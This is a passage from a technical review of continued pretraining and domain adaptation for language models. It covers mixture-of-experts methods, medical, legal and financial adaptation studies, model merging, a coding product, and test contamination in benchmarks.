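Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, keep the domains apart and let the model choose between them for every token. They made three copies of Llama-2 7B and trained them separately on 201 billion tokens of mathematical text, 210 billion of code and 42 billion of Wikipedia. So far this follows Branch-Train-Merge. They then built a single model in which each layer holds four feedforward networks, one from each copy and one from the original Llama-2. The attention weights and all other parameters are averages over the four models.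 A small new router computes

$$\text{FF}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{4} g_i(x)\,\text{FF}_i(x)$$

where the weights $g_i$ are zero for all but the two networks with the highest router scores. If those scores are 2 for code and 1 for mathematics, the code network gets 73% of the weight and the mathematics network 27%. The combined model then trained on another 80 billion tokens from all the domains and from Llama-2's original pretraining data, so that the router could learn and the averaged weights could adjust.

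Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared this model with a dense model trained on the same text in the same order. Another baseline, sparse upcycling, also has four feedforward networks and a router, but its networks start as identical copies of Llama-2's and never train separately. The overall average covers twelve benchmarks, including MMLU and tests of reasoning.

| Model | Further training tokens | Parameters used per token | Mathematics | Code | Knowledge | Overall |
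|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | None | 6.7B | 8.6 | 16.8 | 37.4 | 40.7 |
| Dense | 533B | 6.7B | 18.3 | 25.8 | 39.6 | 44.5 |
| Identical copies, equal data | 533B | 11.1B | 28.1 | 34.7 | 34.0 | 46.3 |
| Identical copies, similar compute | 252B | 11.1B | 28.2 | 30.7 | 41.3 | 47.3 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, two experts | 533B | 11.1B | 27.4 | 34.0 | 41.0 | 47.9 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, one expert | 613B | 6.7B | 26.4 | 31.5 | 40.1 | 47.3 |

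Branch-Train-MiX scored 3.4 points above the dense model overall. Unlike ADEPT's, this gain was mainly in the new domains, with leads of 9.1 points in mathematics and 8.2 in code. The dense model had forgotten little, matching the original Llama-2 on reasoning and beating it on knowledge. The version of Branch-Train-MiX that uses one expert at a time needs about as much computation per token as the dense model and still led by 2.8 points, so extra computation explains only a small part of the gain. That version still has to store 19.7 billion parameters.

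Most of the gain did not require domain experts. With equal data, the identical copies beat the dense model by 1.8 points. With similar compute, they came within 0.6 points of Branch-Train-MiX. Separate training processed more than twice as many tokens with slightly less compute but added little to the scores.

The order of the training text may also have lowered the dense model's scores. The dense model and the equal-data copies trained first on the domain text and then on a mixture that included Llama-2's original data. The similar-compute copies trained on that mixture from the start and scored 7.3 points higher on knowledge than the equal-data copies, with less than half the tokens. A dense model might have benefited too, but Sukhbaatar and colleagues did not train one on the mixture from the start.

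The separately trained networks seem to hold most of the model's knowledge of each domain. In a shorter run of 10 billion tokens, freezing them while training the router and the other weights did not change the average score. A network's training domain only roughly predicts which questions the router sends to it. The router sent school mathematics questions mostly to the code network and the original Llama-2 network, and used the mathematics network more for harder problems.

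A router can also stop using an expert. Without an extra loss term that encourages even use, the code expert went idle, and HumanEval fell from 27.4 to 19.5 while the score on school mathematics rose from 29.8 to 34.6. Hou and Yurtsever (2026), in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, point out that any change of domain upsets the router's existing balance. When they continued pretraining a mixture-of-experts model, their correction kept the load more even than standard methods did, but perplexity stayed about the same. Balance may matter more for hardware than for accuracy, unless an expert is not used at all.

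Joining experts with a router does not always beat a dense model. In the comparison by Morrison and colleagues, the dense model retrained on all the domains slightly outperformed the joined experts. FlexOlmo joins experts mainly to keep data private.

### Using the router to decide what to train

Some models already have many experts, so a developer can train a few of them instead of adding more. Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*. They used OLMoE, a mostly English model with 64 experts in each layer, eight of which process any given token. They first continued pretraining the whole model on 35 billion tokens in seven languages, including Spanish, Hindi and Finnish.

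Contrary to expectations, the experts divided up by language only in the last layers. In most of the network, the non-English languages came to use a wider range of experts than before. Languages that shared more of their vocabulary tended to use the same experts, with a rank correlation of −0.56 between shared vocabulary and difference in routing. Shared vocabulary predicted routing better than language family did.

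The researchers then adapted this model to six more languages, using about 300 million tokens for each. To choose experts for Catalan, for example, they looked at how the model routes Spanish. In the last two layers, they trained the experts whose share of Spanish tokens was more than 1 percentage point above their share of any other language's tokens, typically five to seven experts per layer. An expert that processes 20% of Spanish tokens and 12% of Russian tokens, its next highest share, has a gap of 8 points. A second version also trained the five experts per layer that were most used across all seven languages. The table gives accuracy at picking the grammatical sentence from a pair, averaged over the six new languages.

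| What trained on the new language | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.9 |
| Random experts | 73.8 |
| Experts for the related language | 78.7 |
| Those experts and the shared ones | 83.6 |
| All experts in the last two layers | 84.6 |
| All weights | 89.7 |

Routing was a useful guide to which experts to train, since training the same number of randomly chosen experts made the model worse than it was before. The shared experts contributed more than the language-specific ones. Still, updating every weight beat the best selective method by 6 points. On a reading comprehension test in the same languages, the two methods averaged 32.3 and 30.6, not far above chance.

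Selective training takes about 3 GPU-hours per language instead of 32. Khandelwal and colleagues also report a hundredfold saving in arithmetic operations, but their figure cannot include the forward pass. For 300 million tokens and a billion active parameters, the forward pass alone takes about 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, about sixty times the total they give.

To measure forgetting, they extended training to 800 million tokens and retested the seven earlier languages. For five of the six new languages, selective training lowered the average score on the earlier languages by 0.4 to 0.8 points, compared with 1.0 to 2.5 for full updating. After training on Marathi, however, it lowered the average by 12.4 points, compared with 1.8 for full updating, with large losses in Russian and Czech. Because of that one case, selective training caused more forgetting on average than full updating.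 English reading comprehension also fell from 59.0% to 39.0% during the first stage, multilingual pretraining.

### What the comparisons held equal

The studies matched the data more often than anything else.

| Comparison | Data | Training compute | Total parameters | Inference cost | Where the gain lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Pro and full updating, legal text | Equal | Not reported | About a quarter more | About a quarter higher | Mostly the domain, with slightly less forgetting |
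| ADEPT and full updating | Equal | About half the training time | More | Higher, with 11% to 25% more layers | Less forgetting in every case; domain gains vary |
| Branch-Train-MiX and dense model | Equal | Probably about a tenth more | Three times as many | Higher with two experts, about equal with one | New domains |
| Branch-Train-MiX and identical copies | About twice as much | 8% less | Equal | Equal | Small, mainly code |
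| Selected OLMoE experts and full updating | Equal | About a tenth of the GPU-hours | Equal | Equal | None in the new languages; less forgetting in five of six cases |

None of these studies trained a larger dense model on the same domain text, so they don't show whether the added parameters need to be layers or experts. The closest comparison is with Llama-2 13B, which uses slightly more parameters per token than Branch-Train-MiX. Without the extra training on mathematics and code, Llama-2 13B still scored 45.4 overall, above the 44.5 of the smaller dense model trained on the domain text but below the 47.9 of Branch-Train-MiX.

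## Domain-adapted large models compared with general ones

Before choosing what to add to a large model or freeze in it, we need to know whether continued pretraining on a domain still helps when the model's general training data already covered much of that domain. Biomedicine is the obvious place to test this because PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, is the main source of text for medical adaptation, and open corpora for general pretraining, such as The Pile, also contain PubMed articles.

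To measure the effect of adaptation, researchers have to compare an adapted model with the exact model it came from. Developers often publish comparisons with a larger, older or differently built model instead. These can help a hospital decide which model to install, but the difference in scores also reflects the other differences between the two models.

### Medical models against their own bases

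*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven medical language models with their base models on 13 sets of multiple-choice medical questions. The medical models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and were adapted from Llama 2, Llama 3 or Mistral.

Small changes in prompt wording can shift a language model's score, so Jeong and colleagues chose each model's prompt separately. They tried all 110 combinations of 11 question formats and 10 sets of worked examples, and kept the one that did best on validation questions. They then resampled the test questions 10,000 times and counted a win or a loss only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy excluded zero.

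With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. Of the seven, only BioMistral won more often than it lost both with and without worked examples.

Looser rules would have reversed the conclusion. Without worked examples, the medical models won 9.4% of the comparisons, but they won 70.5% when Jeong and colleagues chose the prompt to suit only the medical model and counted any difference in accuracy as a win. The best prompt formats for a medical model and its base can differ in ways that look trivial. On one set of questions, the best format for the medical model Clinical-Camel put the word "Question" between asterisks, while the best format for its base put hash signs in front of the word.

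A tie is weak evidence that two models are equal, because some of the tests are short. On the 135-question anatomy test, if one model is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the questions, a lead of less than about 7 points counts as a tie. But if adaptation generally helped, the adapted models should still win more often than they lose, and here they lost three times as often as they won.

The follow-up, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), covers ten medical language models. It adds questions about real clinical notes and also tests the models after fine-tuning. The table shows the percentages of wins, ties and losses. The knowledge column leaves out three models whose developers had trained them on that column's question sets.

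| Setting | Medical knowledge | Clinical notes |
|---|---|---|
| No worked examples | 9.0 / 56.2 / 34.8 | 28.0 / 36.0 / 36.0 |
| Three worked examples | 12.4 / 49.4 / 38.2 | 26.7 / 16.7 / 56.7 |
| Three worked examples, model can only output an answer letter | 11.2 / 74.2 / 14.6 | 33.3 / 23.3 / 43.3 |
| After fine-tuning on each task | 53.8 / 46.2 / 0 | 6.7 / 90.7 / 2.7 |

The adapted models probably lost many of the comparisons by failing to give a usable answer rather than choosing the wrong one. When they could only output an answer letter (third row), their losses on medical knowledge fell from 38.2% to 14.6%, while their wins hardly changed.

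Some of the wins also come from answering in the expected form. Without worked examples, Clinical-Camel won seven of its eight comparisons on clinical notes. Its base, Llama-2-70B, was not trained to follow instructions, while Clinical-Camel's training data included chatbot conversations. When three worked examples showed the expected form, Clinical-Camel won none of the three comparisons that were still possible.

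Fine-tuning gave the clearest evidence that medical pretraining helps. On medical knowledge, the adapted models won 14 of 26 comparisons and lost none, though the average gain was only 1.6 points. This fits the idea that medical pretraining provides "a better prior". On clinical notes, 68 of 75 comparisons were ties. Text from PubMed may be a poor match for these notes, since journal articles and hospital notes differ in vocabulary, grammar and purpose.

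If newer general models have already learned more medicine, adaptation should help them less. The two medical models built on Llama 3 won 3 of their 8 fine-tuned comparisons on medical knowledge, while those built on older models won 11 of 18. This fits the prediction, but the numbers are small, and the developer of both Llama 3-based models has not disclosed their medical training data.

### What raw text does to prompted answers

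Most people prompt large models without fine-tuning them for the task. A model can learn more about a domain and still do worse when used this way if training on articles weakens its ability to answer questions.

Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*, continued the pretraining of LLaMA-7B on raw text. Its average score on prompted biomedical tasks fell from 44.2 to 41.7, but after both models were fine-tuned on the same tasks, it scored 66.5 and the original 64.2. In finance, the extra pretraining lowered the prompted score by 1.0 point and raised the fine-tuned score by 1.0. In law, it raised the prompted score by 0.8 points and the fine-tuned score by 3.4.

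Cheng and colleagues' remedy, AdaptLLM, adds exercises to the end of each document. A program finds the material by searching for simple patterns, so nobody has to write exercises by hand, and it produces about two per document. If "Therefore" joins two sentences, the exercise asks whether the first implies the second, and the answer is yes. If "However" joins them, the answer is no. Other exercises ask for a summary, with the document's title as the answer, or for a sentence that uses certain technical terms. They also mixed in general instructions, which are example requests and responses on all kinds of subjects.

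The table shows average scores on prompted tasks for LLaMA-7B after further training on different data.

| Further training data | Biomedicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 | 58.6 | 34.2 |
| Raw domain text | 41.7 | 57.6 | 35.0 |
| Domain text with exercises | 44.3 | 60.0 | 37.0 |
| General instructions only | 43.3 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| Raw domain text and general instructions | 44.8 | 61.7 | 34.7 |
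| Domain text with exercises and general instructions | 47.3 | 63.4 | 38.5 |

The full method gained 3.1 points in biomedicine, 4.8 in finance and 4.3 in law. But general instructions alone, with no financial or legal text, gained 3.6 points in both finance and law. Adding domain text with exercises helped much more in biomedicine, where it raised the score by 4.0 points, than in finance (1.2) or law (0.7).

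Even in biomedicine, the improvement may have little to do with medical knowledge. The score on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell from 34.5 to 33.1, and it also fell slightly for a 13-billion-parameter version. That version gained 5.6 points on average, but about 85% of the gain came from one task, judging whether two medical questions mean the same thing.

Cheng and colleagues repeated the legal experiment with GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. Its average score was 35.9 before legal training, 35.0 after training on raw text and 37.7 with the full method. LexGPT, which another developer trained from GPT-J on a different collection of raw legal text, scored 32.1.

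Training on raw text can do much more damage to an instruction-tuned model, one already trained on requests and good responses. In *IKnow*, Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025) trained two small instruction-tuned models on a set of documents, then tested them on questions about those documents, scoring answers from 0 to 100 by word overlap with a reference answer. On news-style articles, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score fell from 34.7 to 0.2 after next-word training that updated all its weights.

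IKnow turns each sentence of the documents into a request and a response. The model fills in a missing word in one version and a missing phrase in another. In a third, it lists who did what to whom in a sentence, or writes the sentence from such a list. Training the same Llama model on these exercises raised its score slightly, to between 35.5 and 36.8.

The collapse occurred in only one of the eight settings in which Zhang and colleagues ran next-word training. The settings combined two models, two sets of documents and two ways of updating the weights. In the other seven, the final score was between 0.4 points below and 2.5 points above the original model's. The 2.5-point gain came from the same Llama model and articles as the collapse, but with a low-rank adapter instead of full updating. IKnow's exercises beat next-word training in 19 of 24 comparisons, but in only one of the six that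 used the adapter on Llama. Each result comes from a single run, so differences of a point or less mean little.

### German medicine

General models have probably had less training on German medical text than on English medical text, so continued pretraining has more to add. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, using 7.3 million German medical documents selected from a large web crawl. They trained three instruction-tuned models on the documents for two passes each, then merged each adapted model with its original to restore its ability to follow instructions. The table shows average accuracy on four German medical tests, with a standard error of 1.5 to 1.7 points for each figure.

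| Model | Original | After continued pretraining | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 49.7 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.1 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 71.9 | 73.5 | 74.9 |

The gains are larger than those in English, at least for the two smaller models. The largest model gained least, but it also had the fewest errors to correct. After merging, the three models made 13%, 15% and 11% fewer errors than they did originally, so their relative improvements differ much less than their raw gains.

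The open-ended answers are harder to judge. In paired comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini chose the merged Qwen model's answers over the original's in 66% of cases. With the 24-billion-parameter model, it chose the original's more often, although merging had raised accuracy on the tests. The merged Mistral-7B mixed languages in 207 of its 216 answers, up from 12 before adaptation, yet GPT-4.1-mini still chose its answers more often than the original's. Either GPT-4.1-mini missed a fault that German patients would notice at once, or GPT-4.1, which counted the faults, flagged too many answers.

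Results from other fields are mixed on whether larger models gain less from domain adaptation. In a later paper by the same group, Malaquias Junior and colleagues (2025) adapted Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to Portuguese law, medicine and accounting. The adapted models beat the general ones at every size for the same compute, and the advantage grew with size. The researchers measured perplexity on multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect the quality of written answers.

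### Following one adaptation from start to finish

That later paper, *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, November 2026), tracks medical knowledge and answer quality separately during adaptation. The researchers adapted eight instruction-tuned Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, four from Qwen2.5 and four from Qwen3. They trained each model for one pass over the same German medical documents, about 9.5 billion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter run took about 250 H100 GPU-hours. They saved 18 checkpoints per run and merged each one with the original model before testing it.

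The merging method is spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP:

$$\theta=\frac{\sin((1-t)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_{\text{original}}+\frac{\sin(t\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_{\text{adapted}}$$

Here *Ω* is the angle between the two sets of weights and *t* is the share given to the adapted model. Averaging two vectors of equal length that point in different directions gives a shorter vector, and this formula keeps the length the same. The correction makes little difference when the angle is small. At 10 degrees and *t* = 0.5, each model's weights are multiplied by 0.502, compared with 0.5 in a plain average.

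Doll and colleagues varied *t* by layer. For the attention weights, it goes from 0 in the first layer to 1 in the last, with some ups and downs between, and for the feedforward weights it follows the reverse pattern. They used the same settings for every model and did not test alternatives.

They measured knowledge by accuracy on four multiple-choice tests. For answer quality, each checkpoint and its original model answered 216 medical prompts, and GPT-5-mini picked the better answer or declared a tie. They then fitted a curve to each measure:

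$$y(x)=y_0+(A-y_0)\left(1-e^{-x/\tau}\right)$$

where *x* is the number of training tokens, $y_0$ is the starting level, *A* is the final level and *τ* sets the speed. The model reaches 90% of the total gain after *τ* ln 10, or about 2.3*τ*, tokens.

Preference for the adapted model's answers reached this point after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, and multiple-choice accuracy after 3.5 billion. The accuracy curves for two models were too noisy to fit. Preference levelled off first in five of the other six. With so few models, the difference could be chance (p = 0.06), and the confidence interval for the typical delay runs from −0.3 to 3.9 billion tokens.

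The learning rate may explain part of the delay. It rose for the first tenth of training, about a billion tokens, and then fell gradually until the end. The falling rate, rather than the extra text, may have produced some of the late gain in knowledge. Doll and colleagues did not test shorter runs that each had a complete learning-rate schedule.

### What the early gains consist of

Doll and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate the same answers for helpfulness, clarity, engagement, depth and factual accuracy. Helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, while factual accuracy kept rising, most visibly in the Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The mix of words in the answers, which can be measured without a judge, also changed early. In the five models with a clear curve, 90% of the total shift away from the original model's mix had happened after a median of 1.9 billion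 tokens. The models may therefore come to sound more like medical text before their medical knowledge improves much.

HealthBench is a stricter test, because physicians wrote the rules for scoring its health conversations. Only two of the eight adapted models scored above their originals, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 0.6B, which also had the clearest gains on the multiple-choice tests. Qwen2.5 7B rose from about 0.155 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The three larger Qwen3 models all scored below their originals. The judge's preferences alone would have suggested that nearly every model had improved. The HealthBench test used only 180 conversations, 151 of them machine translations, so small differences are unreliable.

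The benefit also depended on the original model. In the judge's comparisons, the Qwen2.5 models mostly gained more than the Qwen3 models, and the adapted Qwen3 8B did slightly worse than its original. It also gained almost nothing on the multiple-choice tests. These results are consistent with newer general models having less left to learn, but the two generations differ in much more than their medical training data, which Qwen's developers have not published.

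Merging protected general abilities well. The clearest case is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, here in German.

| Model | Original | After continued pretraining | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 24.7 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.0 | 62.8 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.2 | 57.9 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.8 | 72.0 | 76.2 |

Continued pretraining lowered the score in seven of the eight models, and merging raised it again in all eight. Six merged models finished above their originals. Averaged over five general tests, every merged model did at least as well as its original. (The paper's average for the original Qwen2.5 3B, 41.8, is an arithmetic slip. Its five scores average 50.2, still just below the merged model's 50.9.)

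Qwen2.5 7B gained 18 points in mathematics, which is odd because medical web pages contain very little arithmetic. Perhaps the extra German text made the model better at reading German questions or at giving answers in the expected form. The same effect could raise its scores on medical tests. The November study has no control trained on ordinary German text, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from the medical content. The April study made this comparison, and Doll and colleagues report that it supports the use of medical text.

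### Small adapted models against larger general ones

A hospital with one graphics card may care more about whether an adapted small model can replace a general model twice its size. In the November study, adaptation raised the judge's score for Qwen2.5 7B against the unadapted 14-billion-parameter version from 0.26 to 0.46, where 0.5 means the models are equal. Qwen3 4B's score against the 8-billion-parameter version rose from 0.19 to 0.30. In the April study, Qwen2.5-7B's share of wins against Mistral-Small-24B rose from 9% to 31%.

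These results are encouraging for anyone who has to run a model locally, but the larger models had no extra training on German medical text. An adapted 14-billion-parameter model might regain the lead. The results also rely on a kind of judgement whose scores level off while factual knowledge is still improving. On the medical tests, the merged Qwen2.5-7B was 6.7 points behind the unadapted Mistral-Small-24B.

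In finance, AdaptLLM scored 63.4 with 7 billion parameters, while BloombergGPT, trained from scratch on financial and general text, scored 62.5 with 50 billion. But AdaptLLM's training included general instructions, which alone had raised the original LLaMA-7B to 62.2. The result is therefore weak evidence about the value of financial text.

### A coding product built on an open model

Companies also use continued pretraining to turn open models into products. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a programming model built from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Cursor trained it further on text that was mostly code, first in passages of up to 32,000 tokens and then up to 256,000. Cursor then briefly fine-tuned the model on programming tasks and finally used reinforcement learning,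 rewarding it for good solutions to such tasks.

Composer 2 scored 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public benchmark for fixing software bugs, and 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line tasks. Both scores were measured after all stages of training, so they don't isolate the effect of continued pretraining.

Cursor ran a smaller experiment that comes closer. It gave three copies of Qwen3-Coder, a 30-billion-parameter model already specialised in code, small, medium and large amounts of continued pretraining. Each version then had the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The versions with lower loss on Cursor's own code earned higher rewards after a fixed number of steps. This suggests that more training on code can help even a model that has already had a great deal, and that the benefit survives later training. However, three versions of one model are a small basis for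 a general rule, and higher reward on Cursor's training tasks may not mean that a model is more useful to other programmers.

Cursor's experiment also avoids a common problem by giving both models the same later training. If only the adapted model gets instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, its lead could come from that stage or from continued pretraining. Even with the same later training, a long later stage may obscure the effect of continued pretraining, because it could teach the unadapted model much of what the adapted one had already learned.

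### Undisclosed training data and leaked tests

An adapted model may perform no better than its base for at least two reasons. The base may already have learned the material, or the extra training may have failed to teach it. The first would be a reason to look for text the base was not trained on, such as hospital notes, and the second would be a reason to change the training method. It is hard to tell which explanation is right without a list of the base model's training data.

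Leaked test questions cause a related problem, even when a model is compared with its own base. Suppose a base model answers 60 of 100 exam questions correctly, and adaptation corrects a quarter of its errors, for a gain of 10. If 20 of the 40 questions it missed had been in its original training data, with answers, the base would score 80 and the same adaptation would gain only 5. A leak into the adaptation corpus instead makes continued pretraining look better than it is. Jeong and colleagues left out question sets known to be in a medical model's training data, but this is possible only when developers disclose which sets they used.

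Translating a test gives limited protection against contamination from training data. Doll and colleagues point out that a German version shares no exact wording with the English original, but a model that learned the answer in English may still answer correctly in German. They could not rule out that Qwen's training data included the original tests.

Programming tests are especially likely to leak into training data, because many come from public code. According to Cursor, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified after finding that leading models could reproduce the official fixes from memory. Cursor therefore built a private test from its engineers' own work, on which Composer 2 scored 61.3. A private test is much less likely to leak, but Cursor also trained Composer 2 with the same tools the test uses and on tasks chosen to resemble its users' work, so the test probably suits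 Composer 2 better than general models.

Newly written documents are a better safeguard if researchers also test the base model on them. A base model with public training data, such as OLMo, also helps because researchers can search that data for the test questions.
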